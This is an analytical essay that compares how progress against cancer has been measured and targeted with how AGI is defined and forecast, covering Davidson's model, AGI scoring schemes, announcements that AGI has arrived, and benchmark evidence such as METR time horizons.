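People diagnosed with cancer in 2018 were more likely to survive for ten years than people diagnosed in 1971–72 were to survive for one. But even with this much progress, the date the goal was achieved depends on the rule for judging it. If the goal is for half of patients to survive, England and Wales had reached it by 1980–81 for one-year survival and by 2005–06 for five-year survival, but were still just short of it for ten-year survival in 2018. Women had reached it for ten-year survival by 2005–06, while the figure for men was 45.1 per cent in 2018.

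The index moves only when survival changes, so a fall in smoking would barely affect it. Its fixed weights also can't correct a misleading survival rate. Coleman and colleagues think PSA testing probably inflated prostate survival in England and Wales too. Bladder cancer survival fell by 7 to 8 points after 2000, probably because doctors stopped classifying some mild tumours as invasive. Coleman and colleagues still prefer survival to death rates, because more and more cancer patients die of something else. That is a weak reason to distrust death rates as a measure of progress, since a patient who is cured of cancer will eventually die of something else.

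### When would the index reach 75 per cent?

The ten-year index must rise 25.2 points from its 2018 level to reach the target. The projected date depends on which past period's trend the forecaster extends.

| Pace assumed | Points per year | Index reaches 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest decade, 1990–91 to 2000–01 | 0.87 | About 2047 |
| Whole period, 1971–72 to 2018 | 0.56 | About 2063 |
| Recent pace, 2010–11 to 2015–16 | 0.28 | About 2108 |
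| Pace needed to meet the target | 1.6 | 2034 |

Projecting the long-run pace and the recent pace from the same data gives dates 45 years apart. Coleman and colleagues think longer waits for diagnosis and treatment explain at least part of the slowdown since 2010. If so, a better-run health service might return to the older pace. Both dates are probably too early, though, because they assume survival will keep rising at a steady rate. Ten-year survival for testicular cancer is already 96.5 per cent and has almost no room to rise, so more of the future gains must come from cancers such as pancreatic, where survival is 4.3 per cent and has hardly changed since 1971.

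The date of reaching a goal can also move after people think they have reached it. According to Cancer Research UK's *Half of all cancer patients now survive at least 10 years* (2014), half of people diagnosed at that time would live for at least ten more years. Coleman's team, which produced the figures, published an index of ten-year survival of 49.8 per cent for people diagnosed in 2010–11, but cut it to 47.9 per cent after eight more years of records. The index for people diagnosed in 2018 is 49.8 per cent, still just short of half. That figure could also change, because the researchers had followed those patients only to the end of 2019 and used a statistical model to project their ten-year survival.

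The rule changed in February 2026, when the UK government set a target for five years instead of ten in *The National Cancer Plan for England* (2026). It wants three-quarters of people diagnosed in 2035 to be cancer-free or "living well with cancer" five years later. Because more people survive five years than ten, the new measure starts closer to 75 per cent. The government puts the share at 50 per cent in 2008 and a projected 60 per cent in 2022. At that pace it would reach 75 per cent in about 2043. To meet the target, progress must be about 60 per cent faster, which is ambitious but much less so than the old target had become.

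Nobody can check the result before 2040, because it depends on how many people diagnosed in 2035 survive five years. The government's web page for the plan, *National Cancer Plan for England*, describes the aim as three in four people surviving "for 5 years or more by 2035", which sounds as though the result will be known in 2035. It also leaves out living well, which is harder to measure than survival. In the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine's *New cancer plan aims for 75% five-year survival in England*, the school's Bernard Rachet says several of the plan's main targets are overly ambitious and its planned increase in diagnostic tests is not credible. Sample (2026) notes in *Can the National Cancer Plan deliver faster care and better outcomes?* that a new government had become responsible for carrying out the plan by August.

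### Davidson's forecast from past research

Tom Davidson's outside view of AGI begins with a list of research efforts that succeeded. A supplement to his 2021 report, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, gives ten examples, including the standard model of particle physics (1895 to 1970), antibiotics (1900 to 1962) and the atom bomb (1930 to 1945). The ten efforts took 78 years on average.

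Davidson uses the list to choose a first-trial probability, the chance that the first year of serious effort would produce AGI. A common textbook rule, due to the mathematician Laplace, would set this at 50 per cent, which is far too high for an ambitious research project. Davidson suggests that an average of 78 years implies a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 50. He then lowers it to 1 in 300 to be conservative, which is also the central value in his main report.

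Each year without AGI lowers the estimate a little. If the first-trial probability is 1/X, then after n failed years the chance for the next year is 1/(X + n). In his favoured version this also means there is an even chance of success within the first X − 1 years. Davidson starts counting in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which makes 2026 the 71st year. If it ends without AGI, the chance of failure in 2027 is (X + 70)/(X + 71), in 2028 it is (X + 71)/(X + 72), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together for 20 years, almost everything cancels and leaves (X + 70)/(X + 90). The chance of AGI in those 20 years is therefore:

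20 ÷ (X + 90)

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 100 years of effort | Chance of AGI from 2027 to 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 14.3% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 5.1% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1.8% |

With a starting guess of 1 in 300 per year, the 71 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 371. The result depends mostly on the starting guess, which Davidson calls both highly uncertain and the most important input.

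In 2021 he published an estimate of an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, and considered anything from 1 to 18 per cent plausible. This was higher than he would have got by counting only calendar years, because he also treated growth in the number of researchers and in computing power as extra attempts. He calculated that the estimate would drop to 4.6 per cent if 2025 ended without AGI.

Because the method deliberately ignores what AI can do, every number in the table would be the same if the AI systems of 2026 were no better than those of 1956. Davidson lists this as a weakness and accepts that for some people the most important evidence is how close AI is to AGI. He also says the method is less useful when we can measure how much of the work is done and how fast that share is growing. The Cancer Survival Index is such a measure, but it still left two possible dates, 2063 and 2108.

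### Adding cancer to the list

Cancer isn't one of Davidson's ten examples, and a forecaster who wants to add it has to decide how to treat an unfinished case. Recording it as a project that took 55 years would be a mistake, because it would lower the average to 76 and make research look quicker. Leaving it out throws away the information that it has taken at least 55 years. If the chance of success is the same each year, the standard estimate of the average is the total number of years spent on all projects, finished or not, divided by the number that succeeded:

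(10 × 78 + 55) ÷ 10 = 83.5

Including cancer raises the average only from 78 years to about 84. If X is set to the average, this lowers the chance of AGI in the next 20 years from 11.9 to 11.5 per cent. Counting from 1937, when Congress first funded the National Cancer Institute, would raise the average to about 87 years and also barely change the forecast.

The average also depends on when each of the ten successes is counted as complete. Davidson dates steam power from the first commercial engine in 1712 to 1860, when steam supplied 80 per cent of American power. He dates solar panels from 1881 to 2017, when they supplied 2.6 per cent of the world's electricity. If solar had to reach 80 per cent, as steam did, it would be unfinished after 145 years and the average would rise to about 88 years. He dates flight from 1900 to 1969, the year of the moon landing and the jumbo jet. Stopping at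 the Wright brothers' flight of 1903 would cut the average to about 71 years. Either change would affect the average more than adding the War on Cancer.

Cancer would also carry more weight if the forecaster entered each cancer site as a separate project. With a threshold of 50 per cent survival, the combined average is about 79 years, almost the same as before. With a threshold of 90 per cent, it is about 115 years. But most of the projects would then be cancers, and it is hard to see why a forecast of AGI should depend so heavily on one field of medicine.

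Missing cases would matter a great deal only if there were many of them. Davidson points out that he picked his examples because they had succeeded and left out many failures, and he cuts his first-trial probability to a third to allow for this. By the same arithmetic as above, tripling the average would take about 28 more unfinished cases, each as long as the cancer campaign. Nobody seems to have counted whether history contains that many for every ten successes. Davidson suggests one could start by collecting the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter and seeing how many arrived.

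He gives two reasons for thinking that AGI is more like the successes than the failures. Researchers would have given up if the field had been a non-starter, and most experts think AGI is feasible. Both points are fair, but they also apply to cancer. Thousands of researchers have kept working on it for decades, and few of them think that curing more cancers is impossible. The two reasons are some evidence that AGI isn't a hopeless project like perpetual motion, but much weaker evidence that it isn't a long one with many parts.

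### If AGI has many parts

Davidson's other reason for caution was that AGI might arrive as thousands of separate AI systems, each specialised for a narrow task. In that case, he wrote, extending AI to every human task might plausibly take more than 100 years and several distinct breakthroughs. The "all parts" rule applies here too. With 1,000 independent parts and an average wait of 50 years for each, the expected wait would be less than three weeks for the first part and about 374 years for the last.

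His main report tests the idea with a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own first-trial probability. At his central estimate, splitting AGI into two parts surprisingly raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 5.4 per cent, and splitting it into 100 raises it to 6.9 per cent.

The chance of AGI in the first 100 years of effort is kept at 25 per cent, whether AGI is treated as a single goal or as two independent parts. For two parts to give 25 per cent together, each must have a 50 per cent chance, so each needs a first-trial probability of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 300. Early success becomes less likely, because both parts would have to come quickly, and the probability moves to later decades. Since the early decades are now over, the two-part version gives a higher chance for the 20 years from 2027, at 6.7 per cent compared with 5.1 per cent for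 a single goal.

If each of the two parts is instead as hard as AGI was in the original estimate, at 1 in 300, the chance for the same 20 years falls to 1.8 per cent. Having many parts can therefore make AGI look nearer or further away, depending on whether the forecaster had already allowed for them in the original estimate. Davidson thinks he had, since many of the past projects on his list also had several parts.

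The model also doesn't specify how many parts people have already achieved, so only one might be left. Davidson notes that anyone who believes several independent parts are still unsolved should lower the estimate, but his method can't count them because that would require looking at what AI can and can't yet do.

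## Is AGI one goal or many?

Davidson's method gives different odds depending on whether AGI is a single achievement or several, and he had to assume an answer. Biologists have established that cancer is many diseases, but nobody has settled the equivalent question for AGI. People disagree partly about how minds work and partly because they use "AGI" to mean different things.

### What people mean by AGI

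The term AGI caught on after 2002, when the researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg wanted a name to distinguish their aim from programs that did one thing, such as play backgammon. Goertzel's definition, quoted in jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, required some self-understanding, some autonomy and the ability to learn to solve problems the system's builders hadn't anticipated.

Later definitions of AGI were mostly less demanding. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, an AGI originally had to do anything a person could, including making coffee or fixing a car. When robots lagged behind, researchers narrowed this to anything a person could do at a computer, and more recently to the economically valuable part of that. These changes brought the goal nearer without any progress towards it, as happened when the British government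 replaced ten-year cancer survival with five-year survival in its target.

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems that could earn $100 billion in profit. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that iPhones have earned Apple hundreds of billions of dollars without being AGI.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorted the main definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement, then applied them to the claim that the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those that require a human-like profile of abilities or efficient learning of new skills. It could not be judged under economic definitions,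 which require evidence that AI is replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts are open to argument, but clearly two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

### The case for many goals

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford, set out the most developed version of this view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Instead of one artificial mind, he proposed thinking about "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform tasks for people. In his slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he says that the range of services provides the generality that the G in AGI stands for. A hospital is general in this sense because it treats many diseases, though no single treatment does.

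Drexler's picture sounds very like the War on Cancer, and it is hard to date for the same reason, since somebody has to decide how many services are enough. But Drexler also treats research and development as a set of tasks that AI can automate, so some of the services would build new ones, whereas a cure for leukaemia can't do research on pancreatic cancer. If he is right, the services are separate but automated research speeds up all the rest, which makes his picture less diffuse than it first looks.

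Drexler says he did not foresee large language models, the single models that now handle a wide range of tasks, but he still thinks his framework fits. Recent events offer some support for it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, an internal model generated the proof, and a different model, GPT-6 Astra, then formalised and verified it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that abilities shown by several systems are not necessarily abilities of any one of them. This matters only if AGI has to be one system rather than a collection.

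In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AGI is not a milestone. They contrasted it with the atom bomb, whose explosion proved that the project had succeeded and had an immediate effect on the world. They think no particular level of AI ability has special significance, and that AI becomes useful one sector at a time, as companies build products, retrain staff and reorganise around them. They also object that OpenAI's definition of AGI, outperforming people at most economically valuable work, describes the world rather than the AI. However capable a system is, it cannot do a medical researcher's whole job if society doesn't allow it to run trials on people.

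Lung cancer screening supports the claim that advances are adopted slowly, since few eligible Americans have the scans. But slow adoption shows only that the impact of an advance has no single date, not that the advance itself has none. Pinkel's team could cure about half of children with leukaemia by 1968, however long other hospitals took to copy the treatment. Similarly, AI could reach a definite level of ability in one year and change most workplaces much later.

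Other researchers divide AGI into unsolved scientific problems. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has named at least two (Bouchard, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*). They are continual learning, where a system keeps learning from experience after its training ends, and world models, which are roughly an internal understanding of how the physical world behaves. Sceptics add planning at several levels of detail, learning from video, learning from a few examples, and reliability. They argue that AGI will take as long as the slowest of these problems takes to solve, and that nobody can forecast progress in basic science.

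The problems on such a list seem to overlap more than cancers do. A good world model, for example, would probably help with both planning and video. If the problems were as separate as leukaemia and pancreatic cancer, the "all parts" rule would apply and the wait could be very long. Reliability applies to every other item on the list, so it works more like the survival rate that counts as a cure than like a separate part. An AI that books travel correctly 90 per cent of the time has solved the problem by one standard but is useless by another, and changing the threshold can move the date by years, as it did for cancer.

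Two scientists reject the idea of general intelligence. The Berkeley psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems need different abilities, and that some abilities interfere with each other. Young children learn quickly because their minds are changing fast, and for the same reason they are poor at long-term planning. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, called the concept "complete BS" in December 2025, arguing that human intelligence is highly specialised.

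Gopnik's trade-off is a good reason to doubt that one system could be best at everything, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could be good enough at everything, because the same person learns quickly at four and plans at forty, and most adults can do some of both.

### The case for one goal

Hassabis answered LeCun within days, calling him "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis argued that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. No finite system, including the brain, is equally good at every conceivable problem, but a brain can learn an enormous range of things that evolution never prepared it for, such as chess and calculus.

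Some of this dispute is about words, since both men accept that the brain has specialities. Still, the human brain is an existing example of a single system that can learn most human tasks, whereas nobody has ever seen a single treatment that cures most cancers.

The brain shows that one system can be general, but not that engineers will build such a system in one step. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a common factor called *g*, though others dispute that explanation. Even if *g* is real, it describes differences between people, all of whom already have a working memory and a sense of space. It is little help in estimating how hard it would be to build those abilities one by one.

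Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, calls language an "AGI-complete" task. Musser explains his argument in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Language models, like chess programs, train on one narrow task, in their case predicting the next word. But predicting the next word well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a model that masters it can also do many things nobody trained it to do.

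If he is right, progress in AI resembles the case where one breakthrough solves everything. Cancer researchers hoped for the same from combination chemotherapy, which cured several cancers but then stalled on most adult tumours. So a method's early success on many problems is poor evidence that it will solve the rest. People who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess, which suggests that human abilities are partly separate. By contrast, Agüera y Arcas thinks a language model has no clean division between its language and its reasoning. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, is unconvinced that today's method is enough. He thinks a truly intelligent system would need to read far less than a person does, not the entire internet.

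The remaining argument for a single goal is that a system able to carry out AI research without people might quickly develop the remaining abilities, however separate they are. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls such a system "Recursive AI" and treats it as distinct from AGI, since it could come earlier or later.

A variation on the 23-part model used for cancer illustrates how much difference a shared breakthrough would make. It assumes that the breakthrough takes 25 years on average, after which each remaining part arrives separately.

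| Average wait for each part after the breakthrough | First part | Twelfth part | Last part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 26 years | 43 years | 118 years |
| 2 years | 25 years | 26 years | 32 years |

In the second row, the completion rule hardly matters because a goal with many parts behaves almost like a goal with one part. Whether AGI is one goal or many may therefore depend less on how many abilities it includes than on whether AI can speed up work on the missing abilities.

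Cancer research gives some reasons for doubt. Javorsky points out that more intelligence doesn't make patients' bodies respond faster in trials. AI experiments run on computers and give results much sooner, so the delay should be smaller, but they still need computing power, and some abilities may need data from the physical world. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such bottlenecks to prevent an arbitrarily large speed-up, although they admit they could be wrong and want early warning systems in case they are. Research also consists of many tasks, so if AI can do nine-tenths of it and people have to do the rest, the human tenth limits how fast the whole can go.

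### AGI as a score

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid choosing between one goal and many by scoring separate abilities and adding up the scores. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the framework behind most modern intelligence tests. The list has ten domains, each worth 10 per cent of the total.

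| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Examiners test each domain with tasks adapted from ones psychologists give to people. One task for on-the-spot reasoning is to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards from feedback on each attempt. To test whether the AI can store memories, they might ask it to summarise the ending of a novel draft it saw the day before. Both models are now out of date, and the points GPT-5 missed don't show what the systems of late 2026 can do.

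The AGI total and England's Cancer Survival Index are both fixed-weight averages of unlike parts, so both can rise steadily while one part stays flat. The index has doubled since 1971, but ten-year survival from pancreatic cancer has hardly changed. The AGI total also doubled while the score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero.

The choice of completion rule also matters as much for AGI as it did for cancer. GPT-5 scored at least 50 per cent in five of the ten domains and at least 90 per cent in only three. Under a rule that requires half marks in half the domains, AGI arrived in 2025. A straight line through the two totals would reach 100 in early 2029, but the same method gives no date for the weakest domain, because its score had not changed.

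An average makes more sense for cancer than for a mind. Each point on the survival index represents patients who survived, and a man cured of testicular cancer is no worse off because pancreatic cancer is still deadly. The numbers of patients with each cancer are also natural weights for the average. Abilities within one mind depend on each other and have no natural weights. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest component. They warn that a system scoring 90 per cent with no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend reporting the whole profile alongside the total. If storing memories counted for 30 per cent instead of 10, and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would drop from 57 to 44.

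Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, built a stricter average to deal with this. It uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent *p*, where *s* is the score in each of the ten domains:

AGI score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. Two abilities scoring 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50, but their mean approaches 30 as *p* approaches 0 and is 18 when *p* is −1. Fourati averaged the results for every value of *p* between −1 and 1, which cut GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 per cent and GPT-5's from 58 (his figure for the total) to 24.

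The idea is sensible, but the scores depend heavily on how zeros are handled. A zero in one domain makes every mean with *p* at or below 0 zero as well, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. At *p* = 0, GPT-5 scores about 15 per cent if that number is a millionth of full marks, and 39 per cent if it is one-hundredth. Anyone who wants a single figure for progress towards AGI has to make choices like this, with no equivalent of the death certificates used to track cancer to check them against.

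Marcus is one of the paper's 33 authors, which makes his criticism of it useful. He welcomes its shift from profits and jobs to cognition, and he likes that it breaks cognition into many facets, since he agrees that cognition is "not one thing but many". But he has doubts about the measurement, because developers can game benchmarks and he considers several of the paper's decisions, including the weights, fairly arbitrary. He wants later researchers to replace the tests as they devise better ones.

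Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the first doubt by describing tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so examiners can reword questions or use newer tests. This makes the score harder to game, but two examiners could give the same AI different scores.

Marcus's earlier definition of AGI required "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". The score has no separate domain for reliability, and the nearest item, avoiding made-up facts, is worth 4 points out of 100. A system could therefore earn most of the points and still not meet that definition.

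### Who says AGI has arrived

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) sets the claim beside the definition in the company's charter, which Brockman did not try to show that Astra met. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), which describes AGI as a marketing term, reports that when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

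Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Both lead companies that gain from the announcement, just as the people who promised a cure for cancer by 1976 stood to gain from the funding. But cancer deaths are publicly recorded, so no NCI director could have announced in 2015 that they had ended.

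Most of the evidence in Astra's favour came from ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and measures how efficiently it works out what to do. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) argues that the lower score is closer to the model's ability, the higher score is closer to that of a whole engineered system, and both abilities are real. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably see part of the gap as a workaround for missing memory. But people also work around the limits of their memory, for example by keeping a diary, and this isn't counted against them.

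ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. On AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office work, Astra scored 41.4 per cent. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an extremely poorly defined term.

The people who have given a verdict were mostly applying different standards:

| Who | When | Verdict | Standard |
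|---|---|---|---|
| Tyler Cowen, economist | April 2025 | Arrived, with OpenAI's o3 | You know it when you see it |
| Demis Hassabis | January 2026 | "Nowhere near" | All the cognitive abilities of people |
| Greg Brockman | September 2026 | Arrived, in his personal view | None given |
| Jensen Huang | September 2026 | Arrived | None given |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas | 2023, and again in September 2026 | Arrived with early language models | An open-ended range of tasks |
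| Joscha Bach | September 2026 | Not yet | Learning and reasoning well from much less data |
| Ben Goertzel | September 2026 | Not yet | Includes a creative spark |

Hassabis made his remark at Davos (Fortune, 2026). By October he expected AGI within two to three years, and he has proposed a test for it. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes this "Einstein test", in which an AI receives only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901 and has to arrive on its own at what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. A pass would be hard to dispute, but almost every human would fail, so the test makes AGI depend on one very rare ability. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage set a broader test of ten very different tasks, with eight successes as strong evidence of generality. Even people who dispute the choice of tasks can check whether an AI has succeeded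 at eight of them, and most entries in the table offer no such rule.

Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini programme, told an interviewer that if he had seen today's models seven years earlier, he would probably have called them AGI, The Decoder reported. He now thinks they still can't learn from experience and make real breakthroughs. People's standards can rise as they see more of a technology, even while the written definitions become easier to meet. Standards also rose, though less sharply, for childhood leukaemia treatment, where a cure rate of one-half astonished specialists in 1970 but would horrify them now.

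Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks the term AGI has stopped being useful. She compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single point from far away but spreads over a wide area once you are inside it. When AI was much weaker, the differences between definitions hardly mattered. Now AI meets some definitions and falls well short of others. She wants people to name the particular change they are worried or excited about, such as fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as people, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

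Cancer officials did something similar when they replaced "a cure" with percentage targets. Not all of Toner's alternatives would be as easy to check, and one of them, AI becoming conscious, may be harder to verify than AGI. Automated AI research is the most promising one for a forecaster, because researchers could measure how much of the work still needs people and it directly affects how long the other abilities would take.

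## Whether AI abilities arrive together or one at a time

If AGI is many goals, as cancer is many diseases, different abilities should need different methods, improve at unrelated rates and reach human level decades apart. Doctors could cure about half of children with leukaemia by 1968, but 58 years later nearly nine in ten people with pancreatic cancer still die within five years. If AGI is instead one goal, the same advances should improve most abilities at once, and an AI that matches people at one kind of work should soon match them at most others.

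Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows AI abilities improving together. But two abilities that improve at the same pace can still reach human level years apart if one starts further behind, so the size of the gaps between abilities matters as much as whether they improve together.

### One factor behind many test scores

Researchers now look for an equivalent of *g*, the common factor in people's mental test scores, in AI models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. They give each model a single overall rating and measure how much of the variation in scores these ratings explain. The share is 100 per cent if the ratings predict every score, and much lower if the benchmarks have little in common.

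Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, ran this analysis in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* on the data behind an index of 39 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) covered 156 models but fewer benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) gathered scores for 39 models, though only 19 had results on all five of his core benchmarks. He also cites an earlier analysis by Ilić and Gignac.

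| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Part of a set of 39 | About 50% |
| People taking mental tests | | | 40 to 60% |

The share of variance that one factor explains falls as the number of benchmarks rises, partly for arithmetical reasons. With five benchmarks, one factor explains at least 20 per cent even if the benchmarks have nothing in common. Explaining half the variance across a much larger set is therefore arguably more impressive than explaining a larger share across a few.

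Newer models are better at nearly everything, which is a serious problem for all of these figures. Suppose a company has one team working on chess and another on translation, and the teams share nothing but a growing budget. Four yearly models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 at chess and 35, 50, 65 and 80 at translation. The two scores correlate perfectly, and one factor explains all the variance, although no advance in chess helped with translation.

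The same analysis of cancer survival rates, with years in place of models, would almost certainly find one dominant factor too, because survival fell for only three of the 23 American cancers between the mid-1970s and the latest figures. Yet the treatments for leukaemia did very little for pancreatic cancer. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and it is nearly as high between benchmarks of different kinds (0.68) as between those of the same kind (0.79). But it gives a similar warning that general ability rises with release date and with the computing power used in training, so models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

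A better check is to compare models from the same period. Krakauer did this with four benchmarks. Among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, one factor explained 92 per cent of the variance in scores. The figure was 64 per cent for models released from September 2024, when companies began building models that reason at length before answering. He interprets the drop as specialisation, but the later group has only four models. Four models can produce at most three factors, so the largest must explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random, and it will usually explain a good deal more. Krakauer says the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

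The second factor in Epoch AI's data is only borderline significant but easy to interpret. Models with high values on it were good at multi-step computer tasks and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and its models were not exceptional at mathematics without extra work on it.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample, more than 4,000 models that anyone can download. Many of these are modified copies of a few originals, and the researchers accounted for this. They chose a structure with one general factor and a separate factor for each of six benchmarks. Larger models did better overall, but as size increased, gains on one benchmark sometimes came with losses on another.

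So AI abilities share a real common factor, with some specialisation beneath it. The data can't show why the common factor exists, because benchmark scores look much the same in the two worlds Epoch AI describes. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, while in a "contingent" one, developers work separately on each ability because customers want them all. AI has had periods that looked like each. The contingent world resembles the period when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go but could do nothing else. The deep world resembles the period when early language models outdid specialised programs at many language tasks by learning to predict text.

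Whether AI abilities arrive together or one at a time can matter to a forecaster even if developers keep funding work on all of them. If they arrive one at a time, an ability nobody funds gets little help from progress on the others, and an ability that improves little despite funding will stay behind. Cancer research also had a common funder, the NCI, which spread its money over many cancers for decades and got very uneven results.

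### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to interpret than a benchmark score. It pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks and times them. For each AI, it then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from how long the task takes a person. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours or can do everything a person can do in two hours. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results.

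The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that it had reached 27 hours by November 2026 on a new and harder set of tasks. They estimate that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026).

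Estimates of how fast AI time horizons double are more reliable than estimates of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January 2026 set and estimated the rest.

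Multiplying the length of tasks AI can do by the same factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the recent pace more impressive, because progress sped up on the harder stretch.

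In follow-up research on other kinds of work, METR found similar exponential trends in several domains but very different levels. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If every ability's time horizon doubles at the same pace, an ability whose horizon is 1,000 times shorter than the leader's needs about ten doublings to reach the leader's current level.

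| Lagging ability's horizon | Doubles every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times shorter | 1 year | 1.9 years | 6.6 years |
| 100 times shorter | 2 years | 3.9 years | 13 years |
| 1,000 times shorter | 3 years | 5.8 years | 20 years |

Large gaps between abilities can therefore close within a few years, unlike the gaps in survival between cancers. Abilities arrive decades apart only when the lagging one also improves slowly, as survival from pancreatic cancer did. Whether they arrive close together depends mainly on whether abilities outside METR's task set double at a roughly similar pace.

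### New puzzles and old theorems

AI lagged far behind people on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an AI into unfamiliar games without instructions, but the gap closed quickly. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup Astra scored 70.3 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent, so the gain was not limited to one company.

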